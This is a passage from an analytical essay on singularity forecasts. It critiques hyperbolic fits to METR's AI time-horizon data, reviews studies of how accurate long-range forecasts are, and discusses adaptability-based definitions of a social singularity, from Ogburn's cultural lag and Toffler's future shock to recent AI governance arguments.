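The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. The time horizon has grown exponentially or faster for years, which has led people to look for hyperbolic growth in it.

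*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a post from 2025, fitted the curve

H = c / (t* − t)^q,

where H is the horizon and c is a constant. The singular date t* depended on the exponent q. It was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. Exponents of 4 and 5 gave dates in 2027, but the author thought anything above 3 implausible. The first two dates passed without an AI system that could complete tasks of every length.

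The fit had already failed for another reason. The post reported a much smaller error for the hyperbola than for an exponential, but a reader noticed that the author had fitted the two curves differently. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves, so the large recent values mattered most, but had fitted the exponential to their logarithms, which gave the small early values as much influence. When the reader fitted both to the horizons themselves, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author agreed and put a correction at the top of the post.

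Even a correct method would not have made the date reliable. With q = 1, two points are enough to fix the curve, and any two rising points give a singularity in the future. Suppose one model had a horizon of exactly one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 came out a year later. METR (2026) estimates the horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Using the 4 hours 49 minutes estimate, the singularity would come about three months after the second model. It would come 15 months after using the low end of the interval, and 19 days after using the high end. An exponential curve would also pass through both points, but would never reach infinity.

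Even with more data points, it can be hard to tell growth curves apart. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* analysed the results task by task and found that four different curves fitted the past about equally well. AI would manage month-long tasks half the time by September 2028 if growth was exponential and by November 2027 on one of the faster curves, while a curve that levelled off almost never reached that level. The paper also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, fitted METR's data with an S-curve whose growth had already begun to slow.

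Infinite growth in a single measure such as this one also doesn't guarantee superintelligence, whereas Kendiukhov's "strong" singularity was supposed to. Suppose that an AI system makes 0.5 mistakes an hour, and that engineers reduce this rate by 0.1 every year. The average time between mistakes starts at 2 hours, rises to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and becomes infinite in year five. This is a perfect hyperbola, produced only by slow, steady progress in bringing the error rate to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares METR's time horizon to this kind of measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with new ideas.

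## 2010 to 2026: studies of how accuracy falls with distance

Every singular date in the growth models came from extending a curve, so its credibility depends on how accurate long extrapolations usually are. By 2005 researchers knew a fair amount about the accuracy of forecasts a few years ahead but much less about forecasts over decades. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for studies that had measured accuracy at ten years or more, and concluded that he could learn little from past forecasting exercises.

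| Fault | Forecast | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague wording | 1964: a central data storage facility with "wide access" will be in use between 1971 and 1991 | "Wide" could mean thousands of users or billions |
| Uncheckable outcome | 1967: the United States will have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000 | Two sources disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15 |
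| No probability | 1977: American cars will average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 | The range doesn't show how sure the forecaster was |
| No baseline | 1975: a planned network of relay satellites will carry data at gigabit rates by 2000 | The network did not exist yet, so it had no trend to extend |
| Weak incentives | 1967: installed power in the European Economic Community will grow a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000 | Nobody could prove the forecaster wrong for decades |

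Even the fuel forecast is less precise than it looks. New cars sold in 2000 averaged about 28.5 miles per gallon in official tests, but all the cars on the road averaged about 22.

Readers can easily mistake a good forecast for a bad one if they have no baseline to compare it with. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000. The actual figure was about 370, but extending the previous ten years' trend in a straight line would have given about 353, a larger error.

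Muehlhauser found that most forecasting exercises had no concrete plan for checking the results. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent ones had ever gone back to check. Forecasters in that position have little incentive to be accurate, since they get attention immediately and face no penalty for being wrong.

### Two attempts to score old technology forecasts

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, which Mullins completed in 2018. Mullins registered a plan in advance, collected long-range forecasts from old documents and released them in a spreadsheet. The study treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen around a certain year, which works for a satellite launch but distorts many other forecasts. The 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was about 3 percent too high, but treated this way it was two or three years early. A 1983 forecast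 that large corporate farms would still be insignificant in number by 2000 doesn't describe an event. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results, though other researchers could score the same forecasts differently.

Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) had a more encouraging result. It assessed forecasts several authors made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and judged their accuracy "respectably high". Using a single target year removed one source of vagueness. But Muehlhauser counted this study among those that shared many of the faults he had listed, and "respectably high" means little without a baseline. Military equipment also takes decades to develop. The F-35 fighter, in service by 2020, was already a development programme in the mid-1990s, so a writer could have predicted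 it by reading about current projects.

Neither study gives a curve of accuracy against distance. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, produced one, but only for about a year ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. The tournament's best performers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better than chance at that distance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

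Curves like this one mix the effect of events being closer with the effect of having less of the question's period left to forecast. Suppose a question asks whether a large earthquake will strike a region during the year. By the end of November, forecasters know whether one struck in the first eleven months. Their accuracy improves as the deadline approaches, even if next month's earthquakes are no easier to foresee than next year's.

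### Three science-fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, set out to check the claim that forecasts about advanced AI can be dismissed because past futurists were so often wrong. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous by being right about it, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research group Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and scored the predictions it found. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. In its stricter column, calculated from the same counts, ambiguous cases and near misses are scored as wrong, whereas Karnofsky left them out.

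| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate | Karnofsky's rate, difficult predictions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

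Karnofsky thought the three writers' collective record was mediocre but far from hopeless, and was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and not obvious. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on the scorers' guesses about how surprising each prediction was when the author made it. The data also don't show how accuracy changed with distance, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb usually filled in the average for that author's dated ones.

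Stricter grading can produce much lower accuracy figures from this kind of material. Changing how near misses count lowers Asimov's score from 44 to 35 percent, and the treatment of vague statements can matter even more. Arb's scorers marked as correct a statement that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". A strict grader would exclude it because no outcome could have shown it to be wrong. On a strict reading, only four of 59 predictions (7 percent) from one of Kurzweil's lists were right. The choice of forecaster also matters. Kurzweil predicted rapid change almost everywhere, while many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be fairly unexciting.

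Using a machine as the judge doesn't remove the problem. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles. It agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had found. But some of that agreement came from Spicer adjusting the model's instructions to bring its scores, which were generally harsher at first, closer to Arb's.

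### Costs as a drifting random walk

Price forecasts can be checked without a judge. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) gives a formula for the expected error of such forecasts at each distance. The paper treats the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. If K is 0.1, a typical shock moves the cost by about 10 percent. The forecaster estimates the drift from the average change over the past m years and extends it τ years ahead.

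Errors then come from two places:

- Future shocks add K² to the variance of the error each year, which makes K²τ in total.
- Past shocks have distorted the estimate of the drift, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years it adds K²τ²/m.

The total is

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Taking the square root gives the typical error in the logarithm, and raising e to that power turns it into a factor. With K = 0.1 and m = 10, the results are:

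| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the estimated drift | Typical error factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.7 |

A factor of 2.2 means that the true cost will be between the forecast divided by 2.2 and the forecast multiplied by 2.2 about two-thirds of the time.

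When a forecast looks further ahead than the ten years of data behind it, uncertainty about the drift adds more error than future shocks do. A longer record therefore helps most with distant forecasts. With 40 years of data instead of ten, the typical error at 20 years falls from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 1.7. Sampson showed in 1991 that the squared term also appears when a forecaster fits a trend line to the data.

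Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the cost histories of 53 technologies. For various past dates, they made forecasts from the data available then and compared them with what followed. Some technologies are much more volatile than others, so they scaled the errors by each technology's K before pooling them. The errors grew with distance much as the theory predicted, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years.

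In this model, forecasts get steadily worse but need never reach a prediction horizon. Future shocks add the same error to the trend forecast as to a baseline that assumes the cost will stay where it is, but the baseline also misses the whole trend. The trend forecast therefore has the smaller expected squared error at every distance, as long as the drift is larger than K/√m, about 3 percent a year in this example. If a cost has been falling by 10 percent a year, the forecast for 20 years ahead is about an eighth of today's cost, with a typical range from about a quarter to an eighteenth. That range is too wide for setting a factory's budget, but narrow enough for a planner to conclude that the technology will probably become far cheaper.

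The formula accounts for uncertainty about the drift but assumes that the drift stays constant. The drift in American electricity use changed after 1973, and no amount of earlier data would have revealed that change. A technology's cost also doesn't determine whether people will want it, as AT&T found with the picture telephone.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored two small sets of the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock had collected for his 2005 book. Both sets had come due by 2022.

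Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly declare itself one, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. They spent about an hour on these questions. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or a region would break away. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if the subject was central to their professional work.

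The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. One baseline always predicts no change. The other gives every case a probability of change equal to the rate at which change actually occurred. This is a demanding test because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | No-change baseline | Base-rate baseline | Generalists | Specialists |
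| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups still beat both baselines at 25 years, so the prediction horizon for these questions was longer than that. Scores got worse with distance partly because more cases change in 25 years than in 5, which makes the baselines worse too. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was about half that of the base-rate baseline. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

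*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the researchers' reply to three commentators, adds a measure of accuracy that depends less on how often change occurs. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. The nuclear specialists scored 98 percent at 5 years and 97 percent at 25, while the generalists fell from 93 percent to 89. On borders, accuracy fell from 86 percent to 75.

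Treisman, one of the commentators, attributed the contrast to how regular the causes are. A country that wants a bomb needs the technical means and a motive strong enough to outweigh sanctions or the risk of attack, and a specialist can check both. Borders change for many more reasons, and knowing a great deal about secession in Sudan is little help in forecasting border changes in Ukraine. Expertise is most useful when the causes are regular but not obvious to everyone.

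Another commentator, Solingen, suggested that generalists relied too much on the general theory that countries in danger will sooner or later arm themselves. The average 25-year forecasts fit that idea fairly well. Generalists gave Taiwan a 7 percent chance and Saudi Arabia 14 percent, while specialists gave them 1 and 6 percent. For India, Pakistan and North Korea, which did test nuclear weapons, generalists gave just over 50 percent and specialists 71 to 75. Iran, the closest case, was an exception. Specialists gave it 52 percent and generalists 46, so the specialists were further from what happened.

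### How much the choice of questions matters

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They included only subjects in which 5 to 25 percent of cases changed over 25 years. The results therefore don't show how well experts would forecast elections or stock markets over the same period. The questions weren't trivial, though, because a forecaster who always predicted no change would have done worse. The nuclear specialists also kept their advantage when the researchers looked only at the countries that did test weapons.

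The small number of events is a more serious weakness. The nuclear results depend on three countries, two of which, India and Pakistan, tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998. The 1988 group had only four nuclear specialists, and the 1997 group had only eleven. The study is good evidence that some forecasts can beat a baseline at 25 years, but weak evidence about how large the advantage usually is.

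Tetlock and colleagues also projected their error curves beyond the data. Just after 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50 percent to every question, while nuclear forecasts would still be better after 100 years. But answering 50 percent is a very easy baseline to beat when events are rare. Always predicting no change to borders scored 0.23 at 25 years, which is better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent. The prediction horizon for borders is therefore probably shorter than the projected 50 years.

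A single event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 nuclear specialists gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and generalists gave 13 percent. None were used, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average score across their 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore limited evidence about who is right on a rare catastrophe.

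Long-range forecasts also require arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Adding the five chances gives 100 percent, and ignoring the longer period gives 20 percent. The forecasters' answers were closer to the correct rule than to simple addition, but they usually raised their probabilities too little as the period lengthened. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced these errors, most of all at 25 years.

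### Which questions stay forecastable for decades

These studies suggest that how far ahead we can forecast depends on the kind of question. Some quantities, such as the number of people over 40, change slowly because most of what determines them already exists. Costs with a long and fairly smooth history can also be forecast decades ahead, though forecasters should expect to be off by about a factor of two after 20 years. Forecasters can also rank a list of candidates decades ahead when the causes are few and visible, as with countries that might build a nuclear bomb.

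Forecasts do much worse when the answer depends on a particular discovery or on a few people's decisions. The date of an invention is usually harder to predict than the cost of something already on sale. Border changes fall between the two in difficulty. The forecasters could pick out the likelier trouble spots, but they gave the changes that did occur an average probability of only about 40 percent at 25 years.

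One subject can include questions of both kinds. A forecaster might predict the price of solar panels in 2045 to within a factor of two but have no idea which company will make them. Anyone who claims that a singularity has shortened the prediction horizon therefore has to compare the same kind of question before and after. Otherwise the apparent change could come from asking harder questions.

Some of the most important long-range questions have no comparable record. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI over the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much despite incentives to share their best arguments. Scores on nearer questions might help readers decide whom to trust. In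 Tetlock's study, the nuclear specialists were more accurate at both five and 25 years. But that was one group on one subject, and the specialists on borders had no lead at any distance.

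## From future shock to social singularity: definitions based on adaptability

Definitions of the singularity based on adaptive capacity don't depend on how far ahead anyone can forecast. In 1904 Henry Adams worried that minds could not keep up with technology. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn tried to measure how far behind society was. He used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions and the change in laws and customs that suits it.

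### Ogburn's half-century

Ogburn's most detailed example was workplace accidents. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence. This worked tolerably while tools were simple and accidents were rare. Machinery made accidents common, and nineteenth-century courts let employers avoid liability if the worker had accepted the risk, been careless, or been hurt by a colleague's mistake. Workers' compensation laws eventually replaced most of these lawsuits with almost automatic payments.

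To measure the lag, Ogburn had to date when the country needed compensation laws and when it got them. No state had one in force before 1910, and by the start of 1922 all but six of the 48 states did. The need was harder to date because nobody had counted the early accidents. Ogburn applied a later death rate of one per thousand to the 3.5 million men in industrial work in 1870 and got 3,500 deaths for that year. He concluded that the country had needed the laws by some point between 1850 and 1870 and got them in about 1915, roughly half a century late.

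Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay, including that the workers who needed the change depended on others to make it and that most state legislatures met only every two years. Ignorance doesn't explain it, since Germany had adopted such a plan by 1884.

Critics attacked the concept of cultural lag as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, though many intellectuals kept using it. Ogburn had partly conceded the point, writing that whether a custom still fits its conditions is often a matter of opinion. In *Cultural Lag*, Briggle and Mitcham object to the metaphor of "catching up" because choosing how to respond to a technology means choosing what kind of society to have. Their objection is weaker for workplace deaths, which nearly everyone wants to reduce, than for Ogburn's claims about the family or representative government.

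A lag alone is not a singularity. If every law comes fifty years late, society stays fifty years behind rather than falling further behind.

### Toffler's future shock

The journalist Alvin Toffler thought that people were falling further behind. He coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, and EBSCO describes it as culture shock, the disorientation of a traveller in a strange country, applied to time. Ogburn had compared one part of society with another, but Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) compared the pace of change with the pace at which people can respond. Toffler added a limit that Ogburn's theory lacked, arguing that there are "discoverable limits to the amount of change" a person can absorb and that future shock is the distress of exceeding them.

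His best evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe. They had asked people to rate how much adjustment various events required, and used the ratings to assign each event a number of "life-change units". The death of a spouse scored 100 and a holiday 13. The researchers could then add up a person's units for a year and compare the total with later illness. In one study, about 3,000 sailors on three US Navy cruisers reported the past year's changes before a voyage of about six months. The tenth with the most change then had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least.

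The scale counted welcome changes as well as bad ones, which suited Toffler's claim that the rate of change matters apart from its direction. He also cited a Swedish experiment in which office workers' stress hormones rose when they watched a comedy as well as a thriller. For the effects of extreme overload, he relied on cases of soldiers and disaster victims, such as a girl who calmly bought a record in a shop that a tornado had just wrecked. He admitted that there was less direct data on too much stimulation than on too little. The soldiers and disaster victims also faced mortal danger along with rapid change, so their cases can't show what rapid change does alone.

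Parts of the life-change research have held up. Wallace, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The social readjustment rating scale*, had 540 adults, mostly in the UK, rate the events again. The new scores were higher than the 1967 scores but broadly consistent with them. The paper also describes an earlier Florida study in which the full list predicted symptoms of stress better than the undesirable events alone did. That supports Toffler, but other studies have found undesirable events more stressful, and *Acceleration of Anxiety, Depression, and Suicide* notes that later researchers have tended to concentrate on them.

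The link to illness is real but weak. According to one review cited by Wallace and colleagues, life events explain at most 9 percent of the variation in illness. Kiecolt-Glaser and Glaser wrote in *Behavioral Influences on Immune Function* that the objective evidence that stressful events cause organic disease "has not been impressive". Some of the correlation may also come from illness causing the listed events, since the list includes items such as a change in sleeping habits, which can be an early symptom.

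Even a strong link would not have supported Toffler's conclusion about society. The scale compares people who had eventful years with people who had quiet ones over the same period. Most of its events, such as marriages and bereavements, have little to do with new technology, so faster technological change needn't produce more of them. For example, moving house is on the scale, and the share of Americans who move each year has fallen from about a fifth in the 1960s to less than a tenth in recent years.

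The AI pioneer John McCarthy, in a reply that borrowed Toffler's title, *Future Shock* (1974), similarly distinguished the pace of technology from the pace of change in how people live. A nuclear power station was a great technical advance, but it made no difference to someone pressing a light switch. By his account, daily life had changed much faster between 1890 and 1930, when electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio came into common use. He blamed the stress of the late 1960s on social and political change rather than technology. He expected technology to start changing daily life quickly again in five to ten years. This forecast was somewhat early, since fewer than one in ten American homes had a computer in 1984.

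Toffler predicted that before 2000, millions of ordinary people would find it increasingly painful to keep up with change. He never said how he would measure the pain, so nobody can score the prediction. A futurist writing in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) thought that people had proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast, but saw a case for the opposite view.

### Two curves that cross

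The best-known illustration of this idea is a chart that Astro Teller, the head of Google's research laboratory X, drew for the journalist Thomas Friedman, who printed it in a 2016 book. It shows human adaptability rising slowly and technology rising ever more steeply until it overtakes adaptability. According to WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman*, Teller thought this had already happened and that people could catch up by "learning faster and governing smarter".

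The chart suggests a way to make the definition exact: a singularity occurs when change exceeds adaptive capacity and the backlog of unabsorbed change keeps growing. In symbols,

B′ = R − K,

where R is the change that arrives each year, K is adaptive capacity, and B′ is the yearly growth of the backlog B. The condition about the backlog excludes temporary overloads. A war or an epidemic may exceed capacity for a few years, after which society recovers.

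Suppose change starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every 10 years, while capacity starts at 4 and doubles every 20. The last column shows how long it would take to clear the backlog if no more change arrived and capacity stayed at that year's level.

| Year | Change per year | Capacity per year | Backlog | Years to clear it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
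| 40 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 32 | 22.6 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 64 | 32 | 231 | 7.2 |
| 80 | 256 | 64 | 2,077 | 32 |

The lines cross after 40 years. Both quantities stay finite, so this kind of singularity does not require an equation with a pole. If both doubled every 10 years, capacity would stay four times as large as change and the lines would never cross. If change doubled every 10 years and capacity every 12, they would cross after 120 years.

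In late 2016, Gizmodo called Teller's chart meaningless because it doesn't define technology, its rate of change, or adaptability. This is a serious objection, because a crossing means something only if both lines use the same unit. In the example, an arbitrary choice of unit can move the singularity by four decades. If someone decides that each new technology demands twice as much adjustment as the example assumes, change starts at 2 and the lines cross after 20 years instead of 40. If each demands four times as much, they cross today.

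Gizmodo also doubted that people were taking up new technology any faster than before. The share of Americans with a television rose from 8 percent in 1950 to 59 percent in 1954. The share of households with a refrigerator rose from 8 percent to about 44 percent in the 1930s, during the Depression. Families can clearly adopt a useful machine quickly, but these figures don't measure how quickly institutions deal with its side effects, which is often slower.

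### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, tried to get a date from data. The post, from February, is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but it reports its method and weaknesses openly. Pedersen collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
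- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly
- the share of code that AI writes

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola of the form y = k/(t* − t) + c to each series, where t* is the singular date and k and c are constants, and tried many values of t* to find the best fit. For four series, the fit kept improving as t* moved further into the future, which means that a straight line described them at least as well. Only the count of papers on emergence had a best date, a Tuesday in 2034. Removing that series moved the date to the edge of the range he had searched, while removing any other series didn't change it. The series on AI-written code had only two data points. When a reader found errors in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date.

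He concluded that machines were improving at a steady rate while human attention to them was accelerating. On this reading, the date marks a "social singularity", when people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines.

The fit can't support that. Pedersen's test compares hyperbolas with each other and, in effect, with a straight line, but not with an exponential. Almost any series that curves upwards will pass it. Suppose that the number of papers simply doubles each year, from 100 to 200 to 400. The hyperbola

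y = 1,200 / (4 − t) − 200,

with t = 0 in the first year, goes through all three points exactly and becomes infinite two years after the last one. The true count that year would be 1,600. A best-fitting date therefore shows only that the number of papers has been growing by larger amounts each year.

The series is also a doubtful measure of attention, because it grows when the field hires more researchers and when "emergent" becomes a fashionable word. It does not measure capacity. Papers on unexpected behaviour are one way people come to understand AI, so a rising count could mean that capacity is growing too.

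Pedersen adds mixed evidence that institutions are already struggling. American employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 but explicitly cited AI for only about 55,000, or 5 percent. His more interesting point is that companies were cutting jobs because of what they expected AI to do, before it could do it.

### Jedlička's social singularity

The philosopher Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines social singularity as a break in social life caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching. A social singularity begins when people's reactions become strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, deployed or governed. Ordinary protest or regulatory delay does not meet this threshold.

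Beliefs about AI could change events whether or not they are true, as in a bank run, where a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička imagines two opposed groups, one that depends on AI for its income and another that loses work or freedom to it. He compares the second group to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He mainly criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI and hardly resist. He thinks these scenarios have little support in history.

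The social singularity could therefore come before the technological one and even prevent it. If a forecast of superintelligence frightened people into stopping the research, the forecast would be self-defeating. RAND's forecasters tried to calculate this effect in 1964.

Jedlička's definition differs from the one based on a growing backlog, and a society can meet either without meeting the other. A country that banned advanced AI in good time, after an orderly debate, would meet Jedlička's definition without having any backlog. If a series of unexpected new technologies overwhelmed a society, its backlog would grow, but it would not meet Jedlička's definition because anticipation would have played no part.

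His threshold is hard to apply because he gives no rule for distinguishing a break from the usual effect of expectations on investment. Investors who spend heavily on AI because they expect a breakthrough are also redirecting its development, and he allows that anticipation may speed AI up. He says the timing is hard to predict, since revolutions often surprise even their participants.

### Capacity rises too

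Toffler treated human adaptability as nearly fixed. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that it has risen, and has perhaps risen faster than the pace of change. His cases compare similar shocks at different times:

- Potato blight in the 1840s killed a million people in Ireland and drove another million abroad. Crawford asks whether any modern event has cost a developed country a comparable share of its population.
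- The world was far less able to respond to influenza in 1918 than to covid in 2020.
- White phosphorus matches, invented in 1830, destroyed the jaws of factory workers, and wide bans took until 1912, more than 80 years. Radium paint, in use from about 1914, caused similar injuries, and manufacturers had stopped using it after 56 years at most.

He gives two causes. Scientists now detect problems sooner, as they did when chemicals began to thin the ozone layer. And faster communication, transport and manufacturing help people respond once they know.

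Crawford admits that he chose the cases off the top of his head and may have picked those that suited him. They also show only that capacity has risen, which is not enough to prevent a crossing. In the worked example, capacity doubles every 20 years and change still overtakes it. Crawford needs to show that capacity has kept pace with change, and a handful of cases can't establish that. But given these cases, anyone who draws adaptability as a nearly flat line has to explain why the improvements of the past two centuries should stop.

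In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If everything sped up together, history would take the same course in less time. But human thought and conversation would not speed up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules.

They illustrate this by squeezing the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Equivalently, technology could advance at its usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

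Their example of a fixed schedule comes from the covid pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration had to give at least 15 days' public notice before its advisers met, and they met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology advanced ten times faster, as much technical change would happen in those 15 days as happens in 150 days now.

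AI could help with part of the work, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept. Suppose a safety rule takes ten years: eight for research and drafting, and two for hearings, votes and notice periods. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, the rule takes 2.8 years. But if technology also changes ten times faster, the rule arrives after as much change as 28 years would have brought at the old pace, instead of ten.

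MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is compatible with most of Crawford's evidence. His cases mainly concern detecting a danger and moving people and goods, which machines can speed up. They focus on the time people need to understand a choice and agree on it. Their argument is strongest where citizens or leaders insist on making the decision themselves.

It is weaker where people can decide in advance. American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the market falls by 7 percent in a day, so nobody has to make that decision during the crash. Legislatures can also shorten notice periods. Von Neumann's 1955 call for flexibility depended on such reforms being possible. But an automatic rule covers only the dangers its designers foresaw, so it helps least when forecasts are poor.

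### Measuring the backlog

Researchers can't measure all of society's adaptive capacity with a single number, but they can measure it in separate fields, and Ogburn's method is a good place to start. They can usually use documents to date both the discovery of a harm and the rule against it, then measure the delay in years. Crawford counted from a product's introduction, which combines the time needed to notice a harm with the time needed to act on it. The delays in the table start from early reports of the harm.

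| Harm | Reported | Rule | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaw disease from white phosphorus | 1845 | 1912, US tax that ended its use in matches | 67 years |
| Lead poisoning from petrol additives | 1924 | 1973, US limits on lead in petrol | 49 years |
| Radium poisoning in dial painters | 1925 | 1941, US safety standard | 16 years |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

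The delays in this small sample get shorter, which supports Crawford, but the comparison is biased towards short delays for recent harms. A harm discovered in 2016 can appear in such a table in 2026 only if a rule followed within ten years, so slower cases are missing. A fair study would list harms when scientists report them and include those that still have no rule.

The backlog can also grow while the delay shrinks, if technology speeds up more than the rules do. Dividing the delay by the time between product generations corrects for this, and the result has no units, which answers part of the objection to Teller's chart. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and Pedersen notes that the rules for high-risk systems have slipped to 2027. During those six years, six generations of models arrive if a new one appears every year, but 24 arrive if one appears every three months,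 even though the legislators take the same time in both cases.

In computer security, researchers can compare how many days attackers need to exploit a newly published software flaw with how many days users need to install the repair. If attackers are faster, machines are exposed for the days in between. Researchers can also count the backlog of known flaws still awaiting repair.

For workers, the comparison is between how long a skill takes to learn and how long it stays useful. According to WorkingNation, Friedman told an audience that nobody could live for 35 years on the knowledge from one degree anymore. If retraining takes two years and the skill then lasts 20, a worker spends about 9 percent of those 22 years learning. If the skill lasts only three years, the share is 40 percent.

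As with the backlog of unchecked mathematical proofs, a rise in the ratio in one field would not be enough. Briggle and Mitcham's objection implies that a legislature may understand a harm and still decide against a rule, so the absence of a rule does not necessarily show a failure to keep up. The most informative ratios would therefore come from fields where most people agree on what should be done. If those ratios held steady while technology sped up, capacity would be keeping pace.

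## Forecasts of human-level AI and how they have been revised

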